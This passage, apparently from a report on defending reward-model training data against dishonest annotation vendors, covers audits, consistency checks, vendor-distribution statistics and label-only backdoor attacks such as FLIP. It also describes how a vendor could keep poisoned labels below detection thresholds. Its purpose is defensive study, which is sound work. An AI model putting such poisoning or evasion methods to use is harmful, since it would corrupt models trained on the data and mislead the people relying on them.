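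They then tested the questions on 90 annotators recruited through the platform Prolific. Each annotator chose the safer of two answers for nine prompts, two of which were golden questions. The golden questions looked like ordinary prompts for half of the annotators, while the other half saw versions containing an instruction to pick a particular answer, as attention checks in surveys often do.

Among annotators who saw the disguised questions, those who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven prompts, and those who missed at least one scored 81.1%. With the obvious attention checks, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%, so the disguised questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better. But nobody in the experiment was trying to do harm, so it didn't measure how often these questions catch sabotage. A saboteur who couldn't spot the two disguised questions and reversed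 5% of labels at random would have a 90% chance of reversing neither.

More planted items would help, and the client needs fewer if the right answers are clear-cut. If honest annotators get 7.8% of planted items wrong, as the better group did on its ordinary prompts, the client needs about 290 of them to notice a vendor reversing 5% of its labels, compared with 1,100 randomly drawn items. This works only if the vendor can't recognize the planted items and isn't saving its false labels for close calls. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* mentions a rule of thumb that the number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of labels. For a vendor with 20,000 labels, that would be 141, about half the number needed here.

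#### Self-consistency checks

Because expert audits need so many items, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing annotators some items twice and checking whether they give the same label both times. The probability of a match is

P(same label twice) = (1 + η(1 − δ)) / 2

where δ is the chance that even a careful annotator picks at random the second time. The check is more informative per item than an expert audit when 1 − δ is larger than c, meaning that people agree with themselves more than with the expert. In the paper's comparison, self-consistency did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on a dataset made up mostly of close calls.

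The advantage depends on people being fairly consistent, and they may not be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people retested after three days repeated only 51 of 75 choices. If they were all being careful, 1 − δ would be about 0.36, well below c, which is 0.6 when a careful annotator agrees with the expert 80% of the time. But that sample was small, and people who see an item again within the hour would presumably repeat their choices more often.

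A consistently malicious vendor passes the repeated-item check. If it always prefers the longer answer, it gives the same label both times and earns a perfect score, which no honest vendor would get. It can also find the repeated items in its queue and copy its first label.

The same thing can happen without malice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can look highly reliable while measuring something the client didn't ask for. For such cases they recommend other tools, including interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and testing statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item.

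A client that discarded inconsistent annotators could even make an attack stronger, because the filter would remove honest people who changed their minds and keep every label from a saboteur who labels consistently. This kind of filter can also change many results. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

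### A trusted sample when most vendors are dishonest

Without any trusted labels, even a sophisticated method has to side with the majority. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a reward model together with a trust value for each annotator. A positive value means that the model follows the annotator's labels, a value near zero means that it ignores them, and a negative value means that it reverses them. The probability that annotator i prefers answer A to answer B depends on

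trustᵢ × (score of A − score of B)

If every trust value and every score changes sign, all these products stay the same. The labels are therefore equally consistent with a group being honest and with that group lying while everyone else is honest.

In simulations, the recommended version of the method learned the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one saboteur, but the wrong direction in all 200 runs with one reliable annotator and three saboteurs. The client could check whether the scores are reversed by labeling a few pairs itself. If the correct scores would match the client's choice on 80% of pairs and the reversed scores on 20%, the majority result from 11 pairs would identify the correct direction about 99% of the time.

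#### Finding the honest cluster

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, by Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, makes this idea precise for a crowd that rates the quality of items. It suits written demonstrations, which people can rate from 0 to 1. The client wants to keep the best items. The theorem uses these quantities:

- α is the share of raters who are reliable, and it can be below one half.
- β is the share of items the client wants to keep.
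- ε is how far the average quality of the chosen items may fall short of the best possible choice.
- k is the number of items each rater must rate.
- k₀ is the number of items the client must rate.

Apart from constant factors, the client succeeds with a probability of at least 99% if

k ≥ 1 / (βα³ε⁴) and k₀ ≥ log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

Neither number depends on how many raters or items there are, provided there are about as many raters as items. If there are more items than raters, k grows in proportion.

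The method relies on reliable raters agreeing about which items are good. Each rater has rated only a few items, so an algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by looking for shared patterns. The reliable raters should then form a cluster containing at least a fraction α of all raters. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large, so if a fifth of the raters are reliable, there are at most five candidates. The client compares each cluster with its own ratings and picks the closest. The client has to rate last so that saboteurs can't tailor their answers to its ratings.

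Suppose that two out of five raters are reliable, the client wants to keep half of the items, and it accepts a quality loss of 0.1. With the constants left out, k₀ is about 780 and k is about 310,000. If only one rater in five is reliable, k₀ rises to about 920, but k increases eightfold to 2.5 million. The client's share of the work, k₀, is manageable and barely depends on how many raters are dishonest. The raters' share, k, is far more than vendors can do if they deliver 20,000 items each. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar say that their k₀ is close to the minimum possible but that k could probably be much lower.

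Treating individual annotators, rather than vendors, as the raters doesn't solve this. A dishonest vendor can no longer win by inventing enough annotators to form a majority, but each fake annotator reduces α. If fakes double the crowd, k increases eightfold. The guarantee also covers only average quality, so with ε at 0.1, a few percent of the chosen items could be thoroughly poisoned.

#### Weighting vendors by their distance from trusted data

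Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, offer a more practical method for a client with a few large vendors. It measures the discrepancy distance between each vendor's delivery and the client's trusted sample, and gives more weight in training to vendors that are close. No vendor has to be close to the others. The client chooses weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimize

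Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

Here dᵢ is vendor i's distance from the trusted sample, mᵢ is the number of items it delivered, and λ is a setting the client tunes on its trusted data. The first term is small when most of the weight goes to vendors whose data is close to the trusted sample, and the second is small when the weight is spread over a lot of data. A very large λ makes every item count equally, as if the client had merged all the deliveries, while a λ near zero makes only the closest vendor count. The formula comes from a theorem that limits how much worse the trained model can be than the best possible one. The weighted distances add 2 Σ wᵢdᵢ to that limit.

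Suppose five vendors each deliver 20,000 items. Two honest vendors have a distance of 0.02, due to chance alone, and three dishonest ones have a distance of 0.10. With equal weights, the first term is 0.068 and the square root in the second term is 0.0032. If the two honest vendors split all the weight equally, the values are 0.020 and 0.0050. Dropping the three dishonest vendors is therefore better than weighting all five equally unless λ is above about 26.

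Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on images of animals, where a model had to recognize attributes such as "black". They split the images into 60 groups of 500, kept one as the trusted sample, and corrupted some or all of the other 59, for example by shuffling the labels or blurring the pictures. Testing 85 attributes with six kinds of corruption gave 510 comparisons for each number of corrupted groups.

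With 50 of the 59 groups corrupted, the method did significantly better than training on the trusted sample alone in 442 of 510 comparisons and about equally well in the other 68. It also beat training on all the merged data in 468 comparisons. When all 59 groups were corrupted, it matched training on the trusted sample alone every time. Methods based on medians worked reasonably well until about half of the groups were corrupted, and then failed.

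In a second experiment, the sources differed naturally. The task was to tell whether Amazon reviews were positive, using 100 trusted reviews of one product and 100 reviews of each of 956 other products. The method had an error rate of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all the reviews merged.

The corrupted image groups were easier to spot than a careful attacker's data would be, because the corruption affected the whole group. Konstantinov and colleagues note that the 2019 theorem also assumes a weaker adversary, which can change the distribution a source draws from but can't choose individual items. The size of the trusted sample also limits how small a difference the client can measure. With a 20% disagreement rate, chance moves the measured rate by about 1.2 percentage points if there are 1,100 trusted labels, and by 4 points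 if there are 100. A vendor that reverses only its 100 trigger pairs changes its distance by at most half a point, so it would keep nearly all of its weight.

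## Comparing label distributions between vendors

Audits take up the client's staff time, but comparing the vendors' label distributions requires only the labels the client has already bought and a record of which vendor supplied each one. The client counts how often each vendor favored the longer answer, for example, and looks for a vendor whose rate differs from the others. This can expose attacks that shared items miss, such as the tilt on toss-up pairs described earlier.

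### Comparing totals

The client can compare how often each vendor's annotators prefer answers with a given property, such as being longer, being more flattering or naming a particular company. The client learns more from this than from the share of labels for "answer A". It should shuffle the order of the two answers, and that share then shows little except whether annotators favor the answer they read first.

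Suppose that each of the five vendors in the running example labels 20,000 pairs, with these results:

| Vendor | Pairs won by the longer answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,040 | 50.2% |
| B | 9,960 | 49.8% |
| C | 10,020 | 50.1% |
| D | 9,980 | 49.9% |
| E | 10,280 | 51.4% |

If all five vendors had the same underlying preference, each would be expected to favor the longer answer about 10,056 times and the shorter one 9,944 times. The chi-square test measures how far the actual counts are from these:

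χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum covers all ten counts, two for each vendor. Here it is 13.3, and vendor E accounts for 10 of that. Five vendors with identical preferences would produce a value this high only about 1% of the time, so the client has reason to look at E.

How small a tilt can the client find this way? The standard error of the difference between two vendors' shares, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is

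√(0.5 × 0.5/20,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/20,000) = 0.005

or half a percentage point. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has an 80% chance of catching a difference of 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.4 points. Comparing each vendor with the other four combined lowers the standard error to 0.4 points, but the client then runs five tests and needs a stricter threshold, which brings the detectable tilt back to about 1.4 points.

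A vendor can create a tilt of 1.4 points by changing 280 labels, all in the same direction. With the 10% overlap described earlier, the client would usually notice random reversals only after a vendor had made about 1,200. The wordiness attack from the first section would be obvious because it creates a tilt of five points.

These figures are too optimistic because they treat every label as an independent draw. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that biases don't cancel out in a large dataset if annotators form their judgments under shared conditions. Even without shared conditions, labels from the same annotator are correlated because each annotator has personal tastes. Suppose each vendor has 200 annotators who label 100 pairs each, and their rates of favoring the longer answer have a standard deviation of five points. The standard error then rises from 0.5 to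 0.7 points, and the detectable tilt from 1.4 to 2.0.

### Reversals that cancel out

A vendor can falsify many labels without changing its totals. If it reverses 1,000 labels that favored the longer answer and 1,000 that favored the shorter one, out of 20,000, a tenth of its labels are false but its totals are the same. The formula for disagreement between vendors also applies to totals. If honest annotators favor the longer answer in a share a of pairs and a vendor reverses a fraction f of its labels at random, the expected share becomes a + f(1 − 2a). When a is 50%, random reversals don't change the expected share, however many there are. When a is 60%, reversing 5% of labels lowers it by only one percentage point.

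Real annotators show the same kind of cancellation. In the comparison of MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts, the two groups chose opposite winners on at least 9% of pairs, yet Jha found that both groups' labels ranked the six chatbots in exactly the same order. (A ranking of six is a coarse summary. Jha estimates that the same differences would almost certainly change the order if there were 20 chatbots.)

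A vendor can favor longer answers without changing how often they win. It could pick the longer answer in 500 pairs where one answer is three times as long as the other, and the shorter answer in 500 pairs where the lengths differ by a few words. The model would learn much more about length from the first group than from the second. To catch this, the client would have to compare vendors on how much longer winning answers are than losing ones, as well as on how often the longer answer wins.

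### Comparing within topics

Running the same test separately for each topic can reveal an attack that doesn't show in the totals. Suppose each vendor has 400 pairs about making tea, and in each pair one answer recommends boiling water and the other recommends lukewarm. Honest annotators favor boiling water 80% of the time, so a vendor that reverses all its tea labels favors it 20% of the time. The gap of 60 points is about 27 times the standard error. But the client will find this gap only if it counts how often the boiling-water answer wins. If it counts how often the longer answer wins, and that was half the time before the reversal, the rate will still be half afterward.

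A cautious client would therefore check many topics and properties. Five vendors, 50 topics and ten properties make 2,500 tests. If the client allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, it would get about 125 false alarms even if every vendor were honest. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, it has to allow only a 0.002% chance in each test (5% divided by 2,500). With 400 pairs per vendor in each topic, this stricter limit raises the smallest difference the client would usually catch from about 8 percentage points to about 14.

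Statisticians who monitor clinical trials have the same problem. In *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) ran 838 tests on each of a trial's 60 centers, or about 50,000 in all. They then combined each center's results into a single score. Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, give a simplified formula:

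score = exp(Σ wⱼ ln pⱼ / Σ wⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the p-value of test j, the chance that an honest center would differ from the rest by at least as much as this one does, and wⱼ is a weight that adjusts for tests that largely measure the same thing. The score is the weighted geometric mean of the p-values. An honest center's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its score is typically about 0.37. A much lower score is suspicious.

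Such a score is good at detecting many small oddities. If all 838 of a center's p-values were half as large as they should be, the score would drop from 0.37 to 0.18, even though few of the individual results would look remarkable. But a single large oddity barely changes the score. If one p-value is one in a million and the other 837 are ordinary, the score drops from 0.368 to 0.362. A vendor that reversed its labels on one topic could produce exactly that pattern, so the client should also check the smallest p-values.

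### Predicting one vendor's labels from the others'

Instead of choosing properties by hand, the client can train a reward model on the labels from four vendors and have it predict the fifth vendor's labels. It repeats this five times, leaving out a different vendor each time. For every pair i, the model gives a probability qᵢ that an honest annotator would favor the longer answer. The client sets yᵢ to 1 if the vendor did favor it and 0 if not, and calculates

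z = Σ (yᵢ − qᵢ) / √(Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ))

for any group of pairs. If the predictions are accurate and the vendor is honest, z is usually between −2 and 2. Unlike a raw total, it allows for the particular pairs each vendor received.

The client can also count how often the vendor chose the answer that the model favored, which reveals reversals that cancel out in the totals. Suppose an honest vendor agrees with the model on 75% of pairs. If a vendor reverses a fraction f of its labels at random, its agreement falls by f × 50 points. With 20,000 labels per vendor, the client could usually detect a fall of about 0.85 points, which corresponds to reversing 1.7% of labels. On the tea pairs alone, agreement would fall from 75% to 25%, and the client wouldn't have to guess that the attack had anything to do with boiling water. (The discrepancy filter described earlier is a broader version of this idea,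 since it looks for whichever model separates two vendors most.)

The method can cast doubt on honest vendors. When the client tests an honest vendor, a quarter of the training labels come from the dishonest one, so the honest vendor may look slightly odd as well. A vendor's labels may also differ from the model's predictions because that vendor is right and the others are wrong. For example, if only one vendor employs doctors, its labels on medical questions may well differ from predictions based on the other vendors' labels.

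### Why the items have to be assigned at random

All of these tests assume that the vendors received similar items. Suppose honest annotators favor the longer answer in 60% of programming pairs and 50% of other pairs. If programming makes up 30% of one vendor's items and 20% of another's, their overall rates will differ by one percentage point, which is twice the standard error, even though both vendors are honest. Assigning items to vendors at random prevents this, apart from chance differences that the tests already allow for.

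Label distributions can also differ because vendors worked at different times. If one vendor labels its pairs in January and another in March, and the client revises its manual in February, the two vendors will have followed different instructions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes looking for changes in label distributions over time, but only after controlling for prompt topic, the version of the model that wrote the answers, and changes to the rubric. A client can avoid much of this problem by sending every vendor a random batch each week.

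If the client has already divided the items unevenly among vendors, a prediction model can correct for some of the differences between the vendors' items. It can't help if one vendor labeled every item of a certain kind, because no other vendor's labels for that kind exist to compare.

### How much honest vendors differ

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference gives a rare public view of two vendors' label distributions. Annotators scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They couldn't choose 0, but some pairs got a 0 when Wang and colleagues averaged and rounded the scores.

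In the three subsets labeled by Scale AI (general, scientific and programming questions), the label distribution had two peaks, near −2 and +2. In the multilingual subset, labeled by Translated, it had a single peak near 0. Translated's annotators were more likely than Scale AI's to call one answer only slightly better.

This difference does not show in the averages. The mean score was 0.030 for general questions and 0.042 for multilingual ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The standard deviations were 2.04 and 1.70, and with thousands of pairs in each subset, that gap is far too large to be chance. A client therefore has to compare whole distributions, not just averages. But unless it assigns items at random, it will get false alarms even when comparing one vendor's labels with each other. For example, Scale AI's mean score was −0.128 on programming questions, about six standard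 errors below its mean on general questions.

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the different shapes. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the answers closer in quality. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when users may have asked simpler questions. An earlier NVIDIA dataset with ShareGPT prompts also had a single peak, which supports the second explanation. However, the programming prompts also came from ShareGPT, and Scale AI's labels for those had two peaks.

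The published data can't separate the vendors' habits from the effects of language, because the vendor and the language changed together. The instructions and the workforce also changed. Multilingual annotators had to penalize answers in the wrong language, and 6% of them were in the United States, compared with about 57% of the annotators for general questions. NVIDIA could have separated the effects of vendor and language by giving each vendor a random half of the multilingual pairs.

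The difference also showed up in the models trained on these labels. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on Scale AI's three subsets and another on Translated's, then tested how well each recognized a correct, concise answer. When the wrong answer was also concise, both models were right about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was wordy, accuracy fell by 24.8 points for the model trained on Scale AI's labels and by 6.4 points for the one trained on Translated's. No attacker caused this gap, though it is large enough to satisfy one who wanted a model to favor longer answers.

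Jha's study of MultiPref is again the best source for a comparison in which everyone labeled the same pairs. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each chatbot's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Some of that variation is chance, but the standard deviation is still larger than the 1.4 points that a client could detect according to the simple calculation. Leaving out close contests wouldn't remove the problem, because the two groups' majority labels differed about as often when the chatbots were far apart in quality as when they were evenly matched.

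Other kinds of annotation show similar differences. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) found small but systematic differences in how often experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model used each category, with larger differences on a more complex task. *Quality Assured* (2024) compared annotation companies with Amazon's Mechanical Turk on the same images. About 20% of the annotated images from Mechanical Turk were spam, compared with none from the companies. A provider can therefore differ from the others simply because its work is better or worse.

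### Setting the threshold with only five vendors

As with the discrepancy filter, differences between honest vendors force the client to raise its threshold. Let τ be the standard deviation of honest vendors' true rates of favoring the longer answer. The standard error of a difference between two vendors, in percentage points, becomes

√(0.5² + 2τ²)

| Spread between honest vendors (τ) | Smallest tilt the client would usually catch | Labels a vendor must change to reach it |
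|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 points | 280 |
| 0.5 points | 2.4 points | 490 |
| 1 point | 4.2 points | 840 |
| 2 points | 8.0 points | 1,600 |

Buying more labels barely helps. With τ at 1 point, the client would catch a tilt of 4.2 points with 20,000 labels per vendor and 4.0 points with an unlimited number.

The client doesn't know τ, and five vendors are too few to estimate it well. Even if the client knew that four particular vendors were honest, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the spread it measured among them. To test all five vendors with a 5% overall chance of a false alarm, it could flag a vendor only if that vendor was about 6.5 measured standard deviations from the average of the other four. A client with long experience of the same vendors could do better by using the differences it saw in earlier orders, provided those orders were honest.

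A common rule of thumb is to flag any value more than two standard deviations above the average. With five vendors, this rule can never flag anyone, because an outlier raises both the average and the standard deviation. The most extreme of five values can't be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the average, no matter how far it is from the other four.

Hatayama and Yasui (2020), in *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials*, analyze the same problem for small trials. They note that the usual methods assume 100 or more sites, of which perhaps 1% or 5% are atypical, and they cite earlier work showing that detection gets worse once more than 10% of sites are atypical. One dishonest vendor in five is 20%, twice that threshold. In the running example, a five-point tilt by one vendor raises the overall average by one point, so the vendor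 appears to be only four points above average.

Their remedy is to model the data as a mixture of two groups, treat the larger as normal, and compare each site with that group alone. In simulations of trials with 48 patients, this improved the chance of detection by at least 10% in the second and third rounds of monitoring. Comparing each vendor with the other four, as above, is a simpler way to deal with the same problem, though both approaches still need an honest majority.

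### Evidence from surveys with fabricated interviews

Survey organizers have used comparisons like these to catch people who invented data. *Fraud in a population-based study of headache* (Ahmed, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) describes a door-to-door survey in six Pakistani cities and the rural areas around them. Two interviewers in Multan submitted 842 unusable records, about a fifth of the survey. The organizers had compared each location with the others and planned one surprise visit to each.

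In Multan, the interviewers had fallen behind schedule, and one had reported a car accident. When the organizers arrived and picked a random sample of addresses to check, they could find only one. The data were also strange. The organizers discarded them and repeated the survey with new interviewers:

| | Fabricated data | New survey | Census-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70.1% | 43.4% | 49.7% |
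| Aged 40–49 | 64.8% | 20.6% | 20.5% |
| Migraine | 51.4% | 25.4% | – |
| Headache on 15 or more days a month | 0.1% | 12.4% | – |

The difference in the share of men is about 11 standard errors. Ahmed and colleagues warn that they might have missed the fraud if they had merged the Multan data with the rest before analyzing it. The false records would then have raised the survey's overall migraine rate by about five points.

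This case resembles the five-vendor example in that one location out of six was dishonest. The dishonesty was much easier to detect, though, because the interviewers had little idea what real headache data look like. The organizers could also compare the results with a census, which doesn't exist for which chatbot answers people prefer.

A German survey of refugees provides a better test of the statistics, because it had more interviewers and the organizers had confirmed which of them cheated. Three of the 98 interviewers had falsified interviews. One invented all 289 of her personal interviews, and the other two started inventing theirs partway through. Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022), in *How to Catch a Falsifier*, calculated 32 indicators for each interviewer, including how long the interviews took, how often answers fell in the middle of a scale, and how often respondents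 gave a telephone number.

The researchers combined the indicators in several ways. They used cluster analysis, which groups interviewers whose indicators are similar, with both Ward's linkage and single linkage. Their own simpler method, the meta-indicator, puts all 32 indicators on the same scale, adds them up, and flags any interviewer whose total is too far above average.

| Method | Falsifiers caught, out of 3 | Honest interviewers flagged, out of 95 |
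|---|---|---|
| Ward's linkage | 3 | 2 |
| Single linkage | 3 | 3 |
| Meta-indicator, 1.75 or 2 standard deviations | 3 | 2 |
| Meta-indicator, 2.25 standard deviations | 1 | 2 |

Two of the honest interviewers the methods flagged had conducted fewer than five interviews each, so a few unusual respondents could explain their results. With a slightly higher threshold, the meta-indicator still flagged both honest interviewers but missed two of the three falsifiers, including the one who had invented the most interviews. Schwanhäuser and colleagues therefore recommend setting a lenient threshold and then interviewing the same respondents again to confirm any suspicion. They caution that the methods may be hard to interpret with a small staff and may fail if most interviewers are falsifiers.

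Some of the indicators have counterparts in annotation, such as the time spent on each item or the share of cautious "slightly better" judgments. Interview length was among the most useful indicators in the German survey, but the survey's own software recorded it, whereas a dishonest vendor may be able to make up the times it reports. The client should rely on timing data only if annotators work on a platform the client runs.

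### Evidence from clinical trials

The trial that de Viron and colleagues analyzed was a study of stroke prevention with 7,040 patients, conducted between 1989 and 1995. One center had enrolled 438 patients, most of them real people who never received the trial drugs. The analysts didn't know which center it was. (Several of them worked for CluePoints, a company that sells this kind of monitoring.)

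Their combined score flagged five of the 60 centers, and the fraudulent one ranked second. It had reported no mild side effects, and its patients' blood pressure and laboratory results varied too little. The center with the most unusual data was honest as far as anyone knows. Its data stood out because its patients were older and sicker than those elsewhere.

De Viron and colleagues then repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the data. Their method could have flagged the fraudulent center by May 1991, when a quarter of the center's data was available. In reality, the organizers' suspicions led to a detailed statistical check in June 1992, and they confirmed the fraud in June 1993 with the help of blood samples. The reanalysis used cleaned data, which may have made the task easier. De Viron and colleagues advise using the method only in trials with at least five sites, and warn that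 it may miss problems affecting more than 20% of the data. A client with one dishonest vendor out of five is at both limits.

Comparisons work less well against more skillful fabrication. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, reviewed 30 reports on ways to spot problem sites in clinical trials. In two of the studies, physicians helped to invent the false data. O'Kelly's study flagged two of 22 sites, but only one was among the three with invented data. Knepper and colleagues caught, at best, six of seven such sites, but false alarms were common. Even in the scenario with the lowest proportion of false alarms, only three of the 11 flagged sites had invented data. Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough for wider use.

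Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, tested their monitoring programs on patients they had made up. The programs caught fake patients whose values were all suspiciously close to average. They missed others because the data didn't fit the programs' assumptions or because a center had too few fake patients.

### A vendor that knows what honest labels look like

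The fabricators in Multan and Germany wanted to skip the interviews they would have needed to produce a realistic distribution. But an annotation vendor that wants to poison a model can pay its annotators to label all 20,000 pairs honestly, count the results, and then change a few hundred labels while keeping the counts the same. Random assignment makes its pairs a fair sample of everyone's, so it can also use its honest totals to estimate roughly what the other vendors will report.

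*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* similarly warns that fabricated patient records can be statistically plausible and lack the anomalies that would set off an automated check.

How much this knowledge helps a vendor depends on its goal. A vendor that wants wordier chatbots can't fully hide a broad tilt toward longer answers, because that tilt is what makes the chatbots wordier. It can offset some of the change with pairs that teach the model little, but if the client also compares the lengths of winning answers, the vendor mostly has to keep the tilt small. If honest vendors differ by about one point, the vendor can still tilt its own labels by up to about four points, which is less than one point in the client's whole dataset.

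Topical flipping is harder to detect by comparing label totals than by using a prediction model, which would show that the vendor disagrees with the others on that topic. The vendor could make the disagreement smaller by reversing only some of the labels, but this would weaken the attack. Trigger poisoning may involve so few labels that these comparisons miss it, as the discrepancy filter does.

### Using comparisons to choose what to audit

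An unusual label distribution is weak evidence of dishonesty, but it is a good reason to look more closely. According to Fronc and colleagues, one of the main uses of statistical monitoring in clinical trials is to help organizers decide which sites need detailed checks. An annotation client can similarly use unusual distributions to decide which labels its own staff should check.

Suppose the client compares each of the five vendors with a prediction model on 50 topics, which gives 250 combinations, and investigates any result more than two standard errors from what it expected. If all the vendors are honest and equally skilled, about 11 combinations will exceed that threshold by chance. Auditing ten pairs from each of these takes 110 labels, compared with 2,500 for auditing ten pairs from every combination. The client can use a lenient threshold because a false alarm leads to ten more audit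 labels rather than the loss of a vendor. Real differences between honest vendors would cause more false alarms, and the client could then audit the largest deviations first.

As in any audit, the client's staff should label the pairs blind, and the client shouldn't tell the vendor what raised suspicion. The staff should also label some of the other vendors' pairs on the same topic, in case the suspected vendor's labels are the correct ones.

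This kind of audit can expose a bias even when no single label is clearly wrong. For example, one vendor chose the longer answer in all 4,000 of its toss-ups. The client notices the high total and pulls 20 pairs that the prediction model rates as close. The client's staff might favor the longer answer in about ten, while the vendor favored it in all 20. The client still can't prove the vendor meant harm, but it knows the labels don't reflect its own standards and can have another vendor redo them.

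## Backdoors that can pass all three checks

Comparing vendors on shared items, auditing a secret sample and comparing label distributions all work by finding labels that are wrong or unusual. Some attacks need so few false labels that a client would probably miss them, and others need none.

### Backdoors made only of false labels

Most backdoor attacks put a trigger into the training data, which is difficult for a vendor that only labels items the client supplies. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) planted a backdoor by changing only some of the labels, an attack they call FLIP. They trained small image-recognition models on CIFAR-10, a public collection with 50,000 training images in ten classes. A model trained on the changed labels still recognizes ordinary trucks, but it calls a truck a deer if somebody adds a faint wave pattern to the picture, even though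 no training image contained that pattern.

With 3% of the labels changed, the attack worked on 99.8% of the trucks with the pattern. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) repeated the experiment and got 99.7%. The model's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points.

If a client divided these images among five vendors, each would label 10,000. A dishonest vendor acting alone would have to supply all 1,500 false labels, a poison density of 15%. By the audit formula, a random sample of 20 of that vendor's images would have a 1 − 0.85^20, or 96%, chance of including at least one false label. The client would immediately recognize it as poison, because an honest annotator wouldn't mistake a truck for a deer.

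A more visible trigger needs fewer false labels. The table compares the wave pattern with black-and-white patches in the corners of the image, using the same type of model for both.

| False labels | Success with wave pattern | Success with corner patches | Density if one of five vendors supplies them | Images to audit for a 95% chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 54.9% | 95.3% | 3% | 99 |
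| 500 | 87.2% | 99.6% | 5% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 10% | 29 |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 15% | 19 |

These rates are close to the attacker's best case. On two other types of model, the wave pattern succeeded 82% and 70% of the time with 1,500 false labels. Dey and Islam used a patch in only one corner and got a success rate of 32%.

A vendor with a fifth of the images would probably also do worse. Jha and colleagues found that the attack weakened when the attacker knew less of the training data, and a vendor sees only its own share. The vendor would also have too few trucks, since Dey and Islam counted 1,297 among the 1,500 relabeled images and a random fifth of CIFAR-10 contains only about 1,000. If the vendor relabeled even half of its trucks as deer, it would report about 1,500 deer and 500 trucks, while every other vendor would report about 1,000 of each. Comparing label distributions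 would expose this immediately.

Reversed labels are much harder to detect in preference data, where honest annotators also disagree. Suppose the client's own labels conflict with an honest vendor's on 20% of pairs. In a sample of 20 pairs, the client would expect about four conflicts with an honest vendor and about six with a vendor that had reversed 15% of its labels, but an honest vendor would produce six or more about a fifth of the time. The client would need about 130 pairs to have an 80% chance of noticing the attack, whereas 20 images were plenty. Jha and colleagues tested FLIP only on images, so it's unclear whether reversed preferences could plant a trigger that appears in none of the client's prompts.

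### Checking labels against features that never saw them

A client without trusted labels can ask whether an item's label fits the labels of similar items. Dey and Islam's simplest audit finds the 20 images most similar to image i and calculates

d(i) = (number of those 20 images with a different label) / 20

Most neighbors of a truck labeled "deer" should be labeled "truck", which gives it a score near 1. How well this works depends on how the client measures similarity. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and two images count as similar if their features are close. Several well-known defenses take these features from a model trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam compared such features with those of DINOv2, a public image model trained without those labels.

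Dey and Islam measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5. In an attack that made the model mistake dogs for cats, the audit scored 0.546 with the poisoned model's features and 0.967 with DINOv2's. To fit the false labels, the poisoned model had learned to place mislabeled dogs among the cats, where they no longer looked odd. When they trained the same type of model on the true labels, the score rose to 0.995, so the false labels had caused the low score, not the type of model.

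They then used a slightly different audit, which compares each image with the average features of every class, to pick out the most suspicious images. They deleted those images and trained again. They compared this audit with SPECTRE, a defense that Jha and colleagues recommend, which looks for statistical oddities in the poisoned model's own features.

| Attack | Success with no defense | After SPECTRE | After the DINOv2 audit |
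|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks become deer | 99.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Cars become trucks | 99.4% | – | 24.6% |
| Cats become dogs | 94.4% | – | 24.4% |
| Dogs become cats | 94.7% | 51.3% | 24.3% |

In the truck attack, the audit deleted 6% of the images and SPECTRE deleted 20%. To catch 90% of the false labels, the audit had to delete 69 correctly labeled images, while SPECTRE had to delete 8,555.

On the three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack survived. Some of that is ordinary error, since a model trained on entirely true labels still mistook 6% of the altered dogs for cats. Dey and Islam counted how many images in one class would still fit in with their neighbors after relabeling, and found no trucks that would fit in as deer but 265 dogs that would fit in as cats. False labels on those dogs are hard to detect for the same reason as false labels on toss-up preference pairs.

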